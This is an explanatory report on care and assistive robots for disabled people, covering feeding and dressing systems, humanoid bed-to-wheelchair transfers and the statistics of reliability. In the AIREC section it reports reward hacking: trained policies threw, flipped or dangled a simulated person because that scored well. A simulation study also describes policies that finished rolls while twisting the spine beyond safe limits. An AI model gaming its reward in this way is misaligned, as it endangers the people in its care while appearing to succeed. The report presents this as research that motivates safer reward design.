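An arm mounted on a wheelchair has more uses than a feeding machine, and nobody has to bring it over or set it up for each task. The user steers it with a joystick, a tablet or some other control. But the arm makes the chair wider and heavier, uses the chair's battery, and can't lift much. One commercial model, the iARM, can lift 1.5 kilograms, according to *Beyond Cybathlon*, so a full two-litre bottle is too heavy for it.

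The 2024 Cybathlon was a competition in which disabled people used assistive technology to complete everyday tasks against the clock. The two leading teams in the robot race final both used wheelchair-mounted arms, and each completed nine of ten tasks. The EDAN team's user completed the toothbrush task in 40 seconds and the door task in 1 minute 37 seconds, but did not finish the dishwasher task. The SmartArM team emptied the dishwasher in 1 minute 45 seconds but failed to hang up a scarf.

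These times come from practised users on a known course, and a newcomer in a cluttered kitchen would surely be slower. The arm is also attached to the wheelchair, so someone lying in bed can use it only if the chair is close beside them. This means it cannot help with much of the morning routine.

### Hoists

The hoist is the simplest of these machines and does the heaviest part of the job, lifting the person with a motor or a hand pump. Before the lift, a worker usually rolls the person onto one side, tucks the sling underneath, rolls them back and pulls the rest through.

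During the lift, the worker has to watch for a twisted strap, a trapped catheter tube or a leg going into spasm. Some people need two workers even with a hoist. The arm that Ye and colleagues built can help with the straps, but not with rolling the person and tucking the sling under them. Several humanoid projects avoid the sling by lifting the person in the robot's arms.

### Dressing

Cloth is difficult for robots because it folds, stretches and hides the body underneath. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deals with putting one sleeve on a moving arm. Once the sleeve covers part of the arm, the camera can't show whether the elbow has bent and caught the fabric, but the gripper can detect the pull.

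Researchers first trained a robot's dressing policy in simulation on arms that stayed still, because simulators cannot yet model cloth on a moving arm well enough. They then tested it on eight people, aged 21 to 29, and used data from the 192 attempts to teach the policy to combine force with vision. In a final test with 12 people, 264 attempts and two everyday long-sleeved garments, the robot covered 85% of the arm's length on average. That average may include some sleeves that went on completely and others that snagged halfway. Each attempt began with the gripper already holding the garment at the right place, so a helper would still have to pick up the garment and arrange it.

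Putting on a whole coat is harder than putting on two separate sleeves, because the first sleeve, once on, limits where the second can go. Many earlier systems stopped after one sleeve, while others used hospital gowns, which are loose and open at the back. In *Dual-Arm Robot-Assisted Dressing with Differentiable Clothing Simulation*, Liu, Han and Wang (2026) use two robotic arms to hold the coat by its collar behind the person.

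Their program models the coat as a mesh of points that resists stretching and bending. As the arms move, it predicts where the cloth will go, fast enough to guide the next movement. It tracks each sleeve's progress on a scale from 0 at the hand to 1 at the elbow and 2 at the shoulder. The robot puts the first sleeve on the person, helps bring the other arm into position, then puts on the second sleeve. It finishes when both sleeves reach 2.

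Liu and colleagues report success in putting different coats on people in various poses. The program requires the person's body size and the coat's weight, stiffness and friction as inputs. The person sits or stands in front of the coat with their arms open, which many people who need help with dressing can't do, and a wheelchair's backrest would be in the way. Neither study covers trousers, underwear, socks or shoes. A coat is also one of the last things people put on, so even a robot that did this perfectly would leave most of the dressing to the worker.

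### Washing

Engineers have been building robots to wash people since at least 2010, some fixed in a bathroom and others mobile, but they had little data on how skilled carers do it. In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026) recorded three clinicians washing six able-bodied adults with a wet wipe. Twenty cameras tracked both people's movements, and each of the clinicians' gloves had 65 pressure sensors.

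In the 128 recordings, when the clinicians used both hands, most of the high pressure came from the hand holding the person steady. A washing robot might therefore need one strong arm for support and a lighter, faster one for wiping. The people being washed also moved a great deal, partly in response to the washing.

The researchers then had a soft robotic hand copy some of the back-washing on a mannequin, at one-twentieth of the clinicians' speed. When it simply replayed the movements, it pressed too hard and shook the mannequin. Adjusting the arm according to the measured pressure mostly solved this, although the pressure still fell in different places from a clinician's. Lakshmipathy and colleagues say the system is not ready for use on people, mainly because no existing method can follow a moving body quickly enough. Ethics rules also kept them from recording the chest and pelvis, so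 the data leave out the most intimate washing, which many people need help with most.

### Mobile manipulators

A mobile manipulator can move separately from the user's wheelchair, unlike an arm mounted on the chair. Henry Evans, who is quadriplegic, has used two kinds at home. The first was the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes how it scooped or stabbed food, wiped the spoon and delivered the bite inside the user's mouth, while the user chose each step on a web page. Nine able-bodied people tested it in roughly 2,000 feeding runs, and Evans then used it to feed himself at home in California.

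The PR2 system cost about $400,000. Evans later had a Stretch, the one-armed wheeled robot, which costs $17,950. *Robots for Humanity* (2024), by Vinitha Ranganeni and colleagues including Henry and Jane Evans, describes that deployment. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues list such home trials as cases where people steered the robot over weeks and it also fed its user. Stretch costs less than a twentieth as much as the PR2, but the user has to steer it during feeding, whereas the PR2 made the feeding movements by itself.

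The four-legged robot in *Beyond Cybathlon* is heavier and stronger than Stretch. Its arm can carry 6 kilograms continuously, and it can open doors, which the paper considers beyond Stretch's abilities. The operator, Samuel Kunz, has very limited use of his limbs and controls the robot with his lips and breath. He can also ask for something aloud. A language model matches the request to an object on a map of the home, and the robot walks there by itself. Kunz then takes over, because the robot does not pick things up on its own.

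In Kunz's home, 13 of 15 attempts that combined walking and steering succeeded. One failed because the robot misheard him and walked to the wrong object, and the other failed because it miscalculated where to go. Kunz also chose two jobs himself and steered throughout, completing all six attempts.

| Task in Kunz's home | Average time | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off a lamp | 1 min 15 s | 3 of 3 |
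| Fetch an apple | 1 min 29 s | 2 of 3 |
| Fetch a drink | 1 min 37 s | 3 of 3 |
| Pick up a tissue and put it in the bin | 2 min 6 s | 3 of 3 |
| Warm up a meal in the microwave | 4 min 13 s | 2 of 3 |
| Pour water and put a straw in the glass | 2 min 13 s | 3 of 3 |
| Plug in his wheelchair to charge | 35 s | 3 of 3 |

Small jobs like plugging in the wheelchair favour a general machine. Kunz had no preference between the robot and a human helper for the two jobs in which he steered the robot throughout, and slightly preferred the robot when it handled the walking itself. But he had trained for about 40 hours for the Cybathlon, and he practised most of the home tasks briefly before the timed attempts.

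At the Cybathlon, Kunz's team came third, completing eight tasks in the final. The team used two robots so that one could walk ahead while Kunz worked with the other, and skipped the door task because getting everyone through took too long. The researchers expect legs to help on stairs and outdoors, but the tasks in Kunz's home did not test either. On this evidence, the robot's advantages over Stretch come mainly from its stronger arm and its ability to navigate on its own.

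All this evidence from homes comes from very few people. Evans, Howe and Ko sat on the same panel of care recipients at the *Enhancing Independence with Physical Caregiving Robots Workshop*, and all three, like Whitneck, have co-authored research on robots they used. Involving disabled people so closely has clearly improved the machines, but it also means that the results come from unusually committed users with engineers on hand.

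### What no device covers

Nanavati and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and found only six on dressing, three on bathing or grooming, three on medication, and none on toileting or getting out of bed. None of the six dressing papers tested a complete system. The later studies on helping people put on sleeves and coats, and on bathing them, have improved the techniques but haven't produced anything a person could use at home.

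| Support task | Nearest machine | What the worker still does |
|---|---|---|
| Getting out of bed | Hoist | Fits the sling, attaches the straps, steers, settles the person in the chair |
| Using the toilet | Hoist, or a toilet that washes and dries | Moves clothing, positions the person, cleans them, checks their skin |
| Washing | Laboratory robot, tested on a mannequin | All of it |
| Dressing | Laboratory robots for sleeves and coats | Nearly all of it, including everything below the waist |
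| Taking medication | An arm or mobile robot that can fetch the packet | Checks the medicine and dose, helps the person take it, watches for problems |
| Bowel care, catheters, tube feeding, wounds | None | All of it |
| Teaching skills, calming distress, weighing up choices | None that can take over; devices can give reminders | Nearly all of it |
| Going to work, college or a night out | Wheelchair-mounted arm for small physical tasks | Plans the trip with the person, and helps with toileting, strangers and surprises |

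Getting up, toileting, washing and dressing take 50 minutes of the 60-minute morning visit, and no machine on the market can do any of them without a worker. A feeding arm could take over the feeding, but the worker would still have to make breakfast, and setting up the arm could easily use up the five minutes saved. Its main benefit in the morning would be to let the person eat at their own pace while the worker does something else.

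Nearly every robot in this section is for someone who knows exactly what they want done but can't move their limbs to do it. A better gripper would do little for the many people with an intellectual or psychosocial disability who mainly need prompting, teaching or encouragement.

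## Can a humanoid lift and move a person?

Nobody has yet reported a humanoid transferring a person by itself. Humanoids have carried people from bed to wheelchair with a caregiver doing part of the job. In 2026, a humanoid made the same transfer without help, but with a 15-kilogram mannequin.

### Why transfers are a hard test

A limp person lifted under the back and knees is an awkward load because the weight shifts as the head tips back, an arm slides off and the hips sag. AIREC, the humanoid that carried the mannequin, must coordinate 35 separate movements of its own. The simplified simulated person it trained on has another 15 joints, which the robot can't control directly.

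Contact is the other difficulty. A robot can pick up a cup with its fingertips, but it has to hold a person with its forearms, upper arms and chest. To do this, it must push its arms between the body and the mattress, where its cameras can't see them. Every touch against the bed or the wheelchair abruptly changes the forces on the robot.

A person being lifted may lean the wrong way, stiffen with fright or have a spasm. A feeding robot can stop when something goes wrong, but a robot that stops halfway through a transfer is still holding someone, and dropping them could break a hip. The work is also dangerous when humans do it. *Development of a Training Device for Practicing Sit-to-Stand Assistance Techniques* (Yokoyama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025) describes a high risk of falls for patients and of back injuries for the people helping them.

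### The lifting robots of 2006 to 2015

Japanese researchers built a series of humanoids to lift and move people, starting with RI-MAN in 2006. RIBA followed in 2009. RIKEN, the research institute that helped develop it, reported in *New robot to reduce burden on care facilities* (2009) that it could carry up to 61 kilograms from a bed to a wheelchair and back. In *RIBA-II, the next generation care-giving robot* (2011), RIKEN reported that RIBA's successor could crouch and lift 80 kilograms from a futon on the floor, and that rubber touch sensors on its arms and chest measured how hard it was pressing on the person.

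ROBEAR weighed 140 kilograms, down from 230 for its predecessor, RIBA-II, and its joints yielded more easily when pushed. It extended extra legs to steady itself during a lift and pulled them in to fit through doorways. But RIKEN's *The strong robot with the gentle touch* (2015) acknowledged that no care facility was yet using a robot for this kind of lifting, and the research centre behind ROBEAR closed about a month after the announcement.

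TWENDY-ONE, from Waseda University in Tokyo, was closer to a general-purpose robot, with a head, two arms, soft-skinned hands and a wheeled base. In *Design of human symbiotic robot TWENDY-ONE* (2009), Iwata and Sugano set out to combine the strength for physical care with the dexterity for kitchen work, and tested the robot on both. Popular Science's *Twendy-One Nursebot Says Sit Up and Eat Your Jell-O* (2009) gave its weight as 245 pounds (111 kilograms) and called it sturdy enough to lift patients off the ground.

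These machines lifted real people, but Miller and colleagues point out that RI-MAN, RIBA and TWENDY-ONE followed a preset path, while a caregiver adjusted the movement to the person's height and did things like lifting the legs. An agency would therefore still have had to send a worker.

### How AIREC learned to carry someone

Sugano is also one of the researchers behind AIREC, which Miller and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, where a robot policy tries movements in a simulation and gradually shifts towards those that score well. The simulation ran 2,048 copies of the scene at once on a single graphics processor, and the policy became competent in about an hour. The simulated person was 155 centimetres tall and weighed between 11 and 33 kilograms.

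The obvious way to score a transfer is by how close the person is to the wheelchair. With that score and no further guidance, the policy typically threw the person, dropped them into its other hand, or lifted them by one thigh or by the head in the simpler version of the task. In the harder version, the wheelchair was further away, with an obstacle in between. Of five training runs, one produced a policy that carried the person upside down by the ankles, two produced policies that launched them into the air, one produced a policy that flipped them through a somersault, and one succeeded. Throwing scored well because it quickly brings the person closer to the wheelchair.

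Miller and colleagues fixed this by adding three kinds of guidance:

- **Which parts should be close together.** The researchers marked eight points on the robot, including its chest, forearms and hands, and five on the person: the shoulders, thighs and waist. Each robot point has a partner on the person. The policy can observe the distance *d* between partners, and it earns 1 − tanh(*d*/*k*), which approaches 1 as they meet and 0 as they separate. The constant *k* sets how quickly the reward falls. This draws the whole of both arms around the person.
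- **A gate on the reward for carrying.** Moving the person towards the chair earns little unless the robot's hands and forearms stay near their partners. The gate multiplies the carrying reward by 1/(1 + e^((*d* − 0.3)/*s*)), where *d* is now the largest of those distances in metres and *s* sets how sharply the gate closes. At 30 centimetres the reward is halved, and beyond that it shrinks towards nothing, so throwing no longer pays.
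- **A rough path for the person's body.** A curve leads up from the bed, around any obstacle and down into the seat. The policy earns more for taking the person along it in order, but only has to pass within 25 centimetres of each marker.

With all three, every training run produced much the same style of carry. The path is only a guide, and the policy followed it closely early in training before drifting towards a different route.

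The experiments on people compared all three kinds of guidance together with none, so they don't show which one stopped the throwing. The ball-and-box task shows more about what each one does. Without guidance, the robot pushed the ball with one hand. Once it could observe and earn rewards for the other distances, it hugged the ball and lifted it, but then threw it. With the gate, the robot held on to the ball but got stuck against the side of the box. The path then guided it up and over the side.

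When the researchers rewarded precise placement at every moment, the robot rushed to the chair, because arriving sooner earned more reward, and placed the person badly. They switched to rewarding improvement in placement, so that the total reward no longer depended on how fast the robot got there.

In simulation, a policy could adapt to different weights, and to heights from 115 to 180 centimetres, in most cases. When the researchers added random shoves of 300 to 500 newtons to the person's chest to imitate spasms and tremors, the policy learned to wrap a hand over the person's shoulder and hold them closer. However, a shove to the chest only crudely imitates a spasm that suddenly straightens both legs.

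### What the real robot did

Miller and colleagues tested the physical AIREC robot with a jointed medical mannequin, 155 centimetres tall and 15 kilograms, dressed in jeans and a jumper. AIREC lifted the mannequin from a hospital bed, turned, lowered it into a standard wheelchair and withdrew its arms. It did this with the wheelchair in two different positions. The researchers believe this is the first time a humanoid has moved a medical mannequin from bed to wheelchair with no human intervention during the transfer.

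But the robot was replaying movements recorded in the simulation. It did not use its cameras or force sensors to adjust the transfer, so if the mannequin slipped, the arms carried on. The physical trial therefore did not test the main attraction of a learned policy, which is its ability to cope with different bodies and sudden shoves. The bed, wheelchair and mannequin had to match the simulation, and the researchers loosely tied the mannequin's wrists and knees together to make it easier to handle.

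Even under these conditions, the same recording sometimes worked and sometimes failed. Miller and colleagues don't give a success rate. They say the work shows that the movement is physically possible but is not a full test of the policy.

The differences between the simulation and the real bedroom are instructive:

- The real motors responded differently from the simulated ones, and the mismatch grew with speed, so the robot replayed the movements at a third of the intended pace.
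- The simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, and early policies leaned on it. A real wheelchair would have tipped over. The researchers retrained the policy with an enlarged virtual chair so that it kept its distance.
- AIREC makes an emergency stop if its balance point leaves a square 12 centimetres across, so the policy had to learn to stay within it.
- Other safety stops occurred frequently while the robot was lowering the mannequin, because several joints were near their limits. The researchers could not fully solve this. Reaching down to a seat 45 centimetres high forced a compromise between a secure hold and good balance.

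The last problem is the most worrying, since a 15-kilogram mannequin weighs about as much as a small child.

An expert operator also tried to lift the mannequin by remote control, moving a puppet version of the robot, but the mannequin kept slipping faster than the operator could react. A remote worker might help a household robot with a dishwasher, but in this case remote control was too slow to prevent a failed transfer.

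### How strong would the robot have to be?

AIREC can carry at most about 35 kilograms. Miller and colleagues estimate what a heavier person would require by calculating the torque, or turning force, at each shoulder. They imagine a 50-kilogram person and the robot's own 25-kilogram arm, both half a metre out from the shoulder. With gravity rounded to 10 metres per second squared:

(50 + 25) × 10 × 0.5 = 375 newton-metres

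AIREC's shoulder motors have a rating of 220.

The calculation gives each shoulder the person's entire weight, even though the robot has two arms. If the arms shared the weight equally, each shoulder would need (25 + 25) × 10 × 0.5 = 250 newton-metres, which is still too much for AIREC but not by nearly as far. The same formula gives these results for other loads:

| Load | Torque per shoulder if each arm bears the full weight | Torque per shoulder if the arms share it equally |
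|---|---|---|
| 15 kg mannequin | 200 Nm | 163 Nm |
| 50 kg person | 375 Nm | 250 Nm |
| 80 kg person | 525 Nm | 325 Nm |

Assuming that the arms share the load equally fits AIREC's known limit better. The motors would then reach 220 newton-metres with a load of 38 kilograms, close to the 35 kilograms that AIREC can carry, while the original version would put the limit at 19 kilograms. The load from a person would probably fall between these two assumptions, because the trunk is heavier than the legs. If the arm behind the back took 60% of a 50-kilogram person's weight, its shoulder would need 275 newton-metres.

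The load's distance from the shoulder matters as much as its weight. Treating all of the arm's weight as half a metre away makes the torque figure too high, because some of it is closer, and holding the person against the chest would reduce the torque further. But the formula assumes the robot is holding still. Starting, stopping and reaching down to a low seat all require more torque.

Miller and colleagues treat strength as an engineering problem because stronger motors exist. RIBA-II could already lift 80 kilograms in 2011. But *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (2024) describes the RIBA family as large, heavy and expensive, because such robots need powerful motors and a base wide enough not to tip over. The paper's own humanoid instead pushes Fuji's Hug, a commercial transfer device that bears the person's weight, and a remote operator can step in when the robot can't manage alone. This compromise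 is similar to having a robot arm fasten the straps of a hoist.

Many people who need help with transfers can stand if somebody steadies them, which takes far less strength from the robot than lifting them. But the robot has to predict how much effort the person will make, because too little help leaves them stuck and too much pushes them off balance.

### Turning over and sitting up in bed

Some of the most useful lifting is done while the person stays in bed. People who can't turn over by themselves need someone to reposition them, sometimes during the night, to prevent pressure sores. A worker also has to roll a person to change a pad. The mattress bears most of the weight, so AIREC is strong enough to attempt both tasks.

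*Deep Predictive Learning with Proprioceptive and Visual Attention for Humanoid Robot Repositioning* (Miyake, Saito and colleagues, 2024) describes how AIREC was taught to raise a mannequin from lying towards sitting. The robot steadies the legs with its right hand, slides its left under the neck to the upper back, and lifts. An operator in a motion-capture suit guided it through the task nine times. The policy trained on these demonstrations repeatedly predicts what the robot will see and feel next, then moves its joints to match. It has to switch at the right time from reaching, when any pressure on the head is a mistake, to lifting, when the robot has to push.

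The robot succeeded in all 30 attempts at the bed heights used in training and in 27 of 30 at other heights. An older design, without the component that weighs up joint positions and forces, failed every time, usually because it hit the mannequin's head. Unlike in the wheelchair transfer, the policy reacted to live camera images and forces. But the mannequin weighed only 8 kilograms and needed about 30 newtons to lift, roughly the weight of 3 kilograms. The other bed heights were also within 3 centimetres of those used in training.

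*Automated Repositioning from Supine to Lateral with a Humanoid Robot* (Matsumura, Miyake and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robot AIREC can turn someone from their back onto their side using a calculated movement instead of a learned one. Cameras in AIREC's head locate the person's joints, and software predicts how the body will roll and plans a path for each hand. The robot lifted one side of every mannequin by more than 48 degrees, slightly over halfway onto its side. In February 2025, the researchers demonstrated the manoeuvre on a man. Reuters' *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population* (2025) reports that the 150-kilogram robot gently placed one hand on his knee and the other on his shoulder, then rolled him over.

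*It Worked on a Mannequin, But Not on a Human*, by Matsumura and colleagues, reports a trial in which a robot successfully turned all six mannequins. The researchers then tried the same movement on seven volunteers, aged from their 20s to their 60s. They planned to compare pushing the knee and shoulder together with turning the knee 15 or 30 degrees first, but they abandoned pushing both together after some volunteers reported pain. Their calculations had already suggested that starting with the knee would require less force at the shoulder.

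The volunteers said that the robot's fingers caught painfully on the shoulder as the hand slid in, and that the hand pressed the shoulder down while turning it. One wanted the robot to push the knees further inward. Matsumura and colleagues plan to try a slipperier hand that comes in from the side. These faults are fixable, and it took only seven people to find them, so it is odd that so few lifting studies include human participants. Healthcare professionals who took part added that patients who need frequent turning often have stiff, contracted joints or fragile skin, so a movement that only annoys a healthy volunteer could injure them.

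### From a mannequin to a person

Successfully transferring a mannequin shows that the robot can reach, hold and balance, but not whether the movement would hurt a person. The score used to train AIREC to carry people covers where the body ends up and whether the robot stays upright. The researchers chose the points of contact partly for comfort, but the score doesn't directly penalise pressure on the skin or a twisted spine.

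A simulation study by Williams, Peiros and colleagues, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), suggests that this omission matters. They criticise earlier experiments, including some of AIREC's, for using unrealistic mannequins, and built digital bodies with a flexible spine and realistic weight. They trained a policy to choose where and how hard to push to roll an unresponsive person from front to back, as a medic might, without bending or twisting the spine more than 10 degrees in any direction. On five bodies not used in training, the policy completed 85.3% of rolls and stayed within all the safety limits in 70.2%.

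Without the penalty for moving the spine, the policy still completed 59% of rolls, but none were safe, and the twist reached 25 degrees. Strong pushes that weren't adjusted during the roll completed about 80%, and again none were safe. So a robot can appear to succeed while harming the person, especially if it can't respond to the body's movements. The limits are stricter than most people need because they are meant for someone who may have a spinal injury, and the original policy's unsafe rolls exceeded the twist limit by less than 2 degrees. But the study simulated only forces on a body, without robot arms, and even then the policy could do little to keep an injured limb still.

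Miller and colleagues regard safety as a more fundamental obstacle than strength. A small change in the person's position could cause a learned policy to make a dangerous movement, and there is normally no guarantee that it won't. They want touch sensors over the robot's whole body, arms that limit their own force, and mathematical bounds on what the policy can do. No robot has yet combined RIBA-II's touch sensing and strength with AIREC's ability to transfer a person without a caregiver. RIBA-II had touch sensors on its arms and chest and could lift most of an average man's weight, but a caregiver had to help. AIREC worked without one, but it couldn't use touch to guide its movements or lift an adult.

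Waseda University wants AIREC to help with transfers by 2050. It set the same date for surgical assistance, so 2050 is not really a forecast for transfers, which could come much sooner. The next useful evidence would be repeated transfers of a jointed mannequin of adult weight, with the robot's policy reacting live and the researchers counting every failure. It would make sense to try healthy volunteers only after that, with a hoist sling already around them in case the robot lets go.

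## How reliable must a support robot be?

The success rate a support robot needs depends on what happens when it fails. AIREC's recorded movements sometimes failed to put the mannequin in the wheelchair. Nobody would accept such failures from a machine lifting a person, but they would be only a nuisance in a robot that picks up dropped pens.

### Four measures of reliability

Robot studies usually report a success rate, the share of attempts that the robot completes. Someone who depends on the robot also needs to know how often its failures hurt them, how many days it works at all, and how long they would wait for a person to come when it fails.

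A robot can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose robot A completes 99% of its tasks, and one in 1,000 of its failures injures the user. Robot B completes 99.9%, but one in 20 of its failures injures the user. At 40 tasks a day, or 14,600 a year, robot A fails 146 times a year and injures its user about once every seven years. Robot B fails only about 15 times a year but injures its user roughly every 16 months. Robot A would be much safer, though its more frequent failures would make it more irritating to live with.

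A robot should sometimes refuse a request. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs for deciding what a robot may do and where, gives the example of a care-home resident who asks a robot for insulin. Eide and Holt want the robot to decline, alert the nursing staff and record what happened. The refusal might count as a failure in a success rate. In someone's own home, refusing could actually be a failure, since many people manage their own insulin and may only need the robot to pass them the pen.

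A minor failure can become serious if help is slow to arrive. *Risks to Service users known to self-hoist and transfer*, a notice from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, concerns a person who used a ceiling hoist with no carer to help. HSE wants care providers to consider the same danger wherever people may hoist themselves with no staff present. A robot is most useful between carers' visits, but using it then creates a similar situation because nobody is there if it goes wrong.

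### Which failures matter most

A rough ranking by consequence looks like this:

| Failure | Likely harm | How soon a person must come |
|---|---|---|
| The robot drops a spoon or fetches the wrong cup | Wasted time | Not at all, if the robot can try again |
| It doesn't deliver a meal or a drink | Hunger or thirst, and worse for some people with diabetes | Within a few hours |
| It leaves someone on the toilet | Pain, distress, sore skin, perhaps a fall if they try to get off alone | Within minutes |
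| It misses a dose of medicine or gives it twice | Anything from nothing to an emergency | From minutes to a day, depending on the medicine |
| It drops someone or lets them fall | Bruises, a broken hip or worse | Within minutes |
| Someone chokes on food it has given them | Death | At once |

It is hardest to say how reliable a robot must be with medicine, because a missed vitamin tablet does no harm but a missed epilepsy tablet may cause a seizure. A missed tablet is also the failure most likely to go unnoticed, because if it rolls under the bed, it can seem that the person swallowed it. A robot that handles medicine therefore needs some way to check that the person took it.

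How reliable a support robot must be depends as much on the person as on the task. Someone who can shout, press an alarm or shift their own weight can cope with being left on the toilet for ten minutes, but someone who can do none of these may be in real trouble.

Eide and Holt sort incidents into three classes. If a departure from procedure hurts nobody, the robot's operator just logs it. A minor injury or a near miss suspends the robot's permission to do that job at that site, and an injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it. The rule on vulnerable people is probably too blunt for disability support, where nearly every user might count as vulnerable and the robot could lose its permission over one bruise. A human worker who bruised someone once while helping them into a jumper would normally get retraining.

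### What 99% means over a day

A robot might give 40 physical assists a day, such as passing a cup, pulling up a sleeve or steadying someone as they stand. If each succeeds independently with probability *s*, the chance of a day without a failure is *s*⁴⁰.

| Success rate per assist | Days without a failure | Failures a year | Average gap between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | 146 | 2.5 days |
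| 99.9% | 96% | 15 | 25 days |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 1.5 | 250 days |
| 99.999% | 99.96% | 0.15 | Nearly 7 years |

A 99% success rate would be enough for tasks where failure only leaves a spoon on the floor, but even 99.99% looks doubtful for transfers. At four transfers a day, a robot with that rate would fail about once every seven years. A support user may need help for 50 years, so if every failed transfer were a fall, that person could expect about seven falls from the robot alone.

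It also matters whether the percentage counts movements or assists. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot which makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. If it performed 40 assists a day, it would make 250 movements per assist. If one wrong movement ruined an assist, 99% reliability per movement would mean that only 8% of assists succeeded, and reaching 99.99% per assist would require fewer than one wrong movement in 2.5 million. Real robots aren't that fragile, because they can miss a cup and reach again. But a company that advertises "99% reliable" tells its customers very little unless it also says what the percentage measures.

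### How much testing would prove it?

If a robot completes *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

A robot with failure rate *p* completes *n* independent trials without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want to rule out any *p* that would make a run without failures less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ≈ 3/*p* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

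Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 assists takes about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure. With one user who needs 40 assists a day, that takes 750 days. If the robot fails once, the test needs about 47,000 trials, which takes more than three years.

An acceptable fall rate takes longer to demonstrate, because transfers are a small share of the assists. If a user has four transfers a day and would tolerate at most one fall in ten years, the limit is one fall in 14,600 transfers. Demonstrating that takes 43,800 transfers without a fall, which is 30 years for one person. A hundred people could complete that many in about 110 days, but they would risk falling before the testers knew the rate. It makes more sense to do most of the trials with adult-weight mannequins, and to involve people only once the rate looks low.

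The same rule shows that Eide and Holt's proposed test is too short. They suggest letting a robot work in a care institution with only occasional supervision, on jobs that don't involve touching anyone, after at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. But 400 hours with no interventions would show only that the true rate is below 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. Testers would need 1,200 hours without an intervention to show that the rate is below 0.25. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated their proposed numbers.

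### When failures come in clusters

All of this assumes that each trial is independent, like a coin toss, but a robot's failures probably aren't. Agia's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), gives two reasons. The robot meets conditions unlike those it trained on, and its errors compound, so that a slightly crooked grip makes the next movement harder. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mistake in one part of the system, such as object recognition, passes bad information to the parts that plan and move.

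Suppose a robot works perfectly on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth something like low winter sun, a new duvet or a different carer moving things around makes it fail at one assist in ten. Its average success rate is still 99%. About 90% of its days now pass without a failure, compared with 67% if failures were spread randomly across all days, but on a bad day it fails at about four of its 40 assists. Many users would prefer this pattern, especially if they can tell on a bad morning that they should phone someone. It would be more dangerous for anyone who depends on the robot for several urgent tasks in a row.

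Clustering also weakens the test results. In the extreme case, the robot either works all day or fails all day, so 750 clean days count as 750 trials instead of 30,000. The test then shows only that fewer than one day in 250 is bad. Since all 40 assists would fail on a bad day, the failure rate per assist could also be as high as one in 250, which is 40 times the limit the test seemed to establish.

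Moving to a new home raises the same problem, and so does a software update. After 750 good days in one flat, a robot has shown only that it can cope with that flat's bed, kitchen and owner. Eide and Holt don't count evidence from a care institution towards permission to work in a private home, which seems right, since homes vary far more. They also restrict robots that keep learning on the job, because after a month of learning a robot is no longer quite the one that passed the test. Applied strictly, this reasoning would restart the 750 days after every update. In practice, a manufacturer would have to rerun a large set of tests before each update and release it to a few homes first.

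Agia's thesis suggests a way to reduce harm without waiting for near-perfect policies. One of its methods monitors a robot for signs of impending failure, such as plans that contradict each other from one moment to the next or a lack of progress on the task. The method doesn't need to be trained on recordings of earlier failures. A robot that stops and asks for help when it is about to fail will still have a poor success rate, but fewer of its failures will hurt anyone.

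### How reliable is human care?

Human workers also drop people, and the UK has some figures on hoists. NHS England's *Patient safety alert* (2015) counted 15 cases in four years in which someone was harmed by falling from a hoist, including one death and three severe injuries. The government's reply to a *Freedom of Information request on hoisting incidents (FOI 21/951)* (2022) gives much larger numbers because it covers every reported incident with a hoist or sling. These ranged from 114 in 2014 to 52 in 2020, an average of about 86 a year. The decline could mean that hoisting became safer or that people reported fewer of the incidents.

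These are counts of incidents, and a fair comparison also needs the number of lifts. If workers in the UK hoist 50,000 people twice a day, which is only an illustrative guess, they do 36.5 million lifts a year, and 86 incidents would be one in about 425,000 lifts. If workers report only one incident in ten, the rate is about one in 42,000, and a robot would need about 127,000 transfers without an incident to show that it was as safe as a worker with a hoist. The guess could easily be several times too high or too low, but it suggests that 99.99% reliability is well short of the human standard for lifting.

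Robots might do better than people at some parts of the job. Lincolnshire County Council's *Reducing Hoist Accidents* reports that HSE analysed 163 hoisting incidents and found that 99 were falls. It lists the wrong size of sling as the biggest factor. A robot with cameras could check the sling against the person's measurements before every lift, and wouldn't skip the check because it was tired.

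The comparison should also include missed care, because many agencies are short of staff. If a worker misses one morning visit in 50, the person loses about seven mornings of care a year, the same as with a robot that works on 98% of days. It would be unfair to expect perfect attendance from the robot when the agency doesn't achieve it.

Human and robot success rates aren't directly comparable, because nobody records a failure when a worker drops a spoon and picks it up. A fair comparison would measure whether, by the end of the visit, the person had eaten, taken the right tablets, avoided injury and got off the toilet when they wanted to. A human mistake also usually affects one household, whereas a faulty software update could cause the same mistake in thousands of homes on the same morning, with too few workers to help everyone affected.

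The right standard also depends on what the robot replaces. If it replaces a good worker who uses a hoist, it should hurt people no more often than that worker does. Someone who would otherwise have no help until evening may reasonably accept a robot that fetches a dropped phone only four times out of five, as long as its failures do no damage.

### What the safety standards cover

ISO 13482, the main international standard for robots in the home, has set safety requirements for personal care robots since 2014. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is replacing it with a wider standard for service robots. The draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers tipping over while carrying a load, collisions, intended physical contact, power failure and wrong decisions by the robot. For most hazards, the manufacturer has to start with a safe design,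 add protective measures such as sensors, give the user instructions, and test the result.

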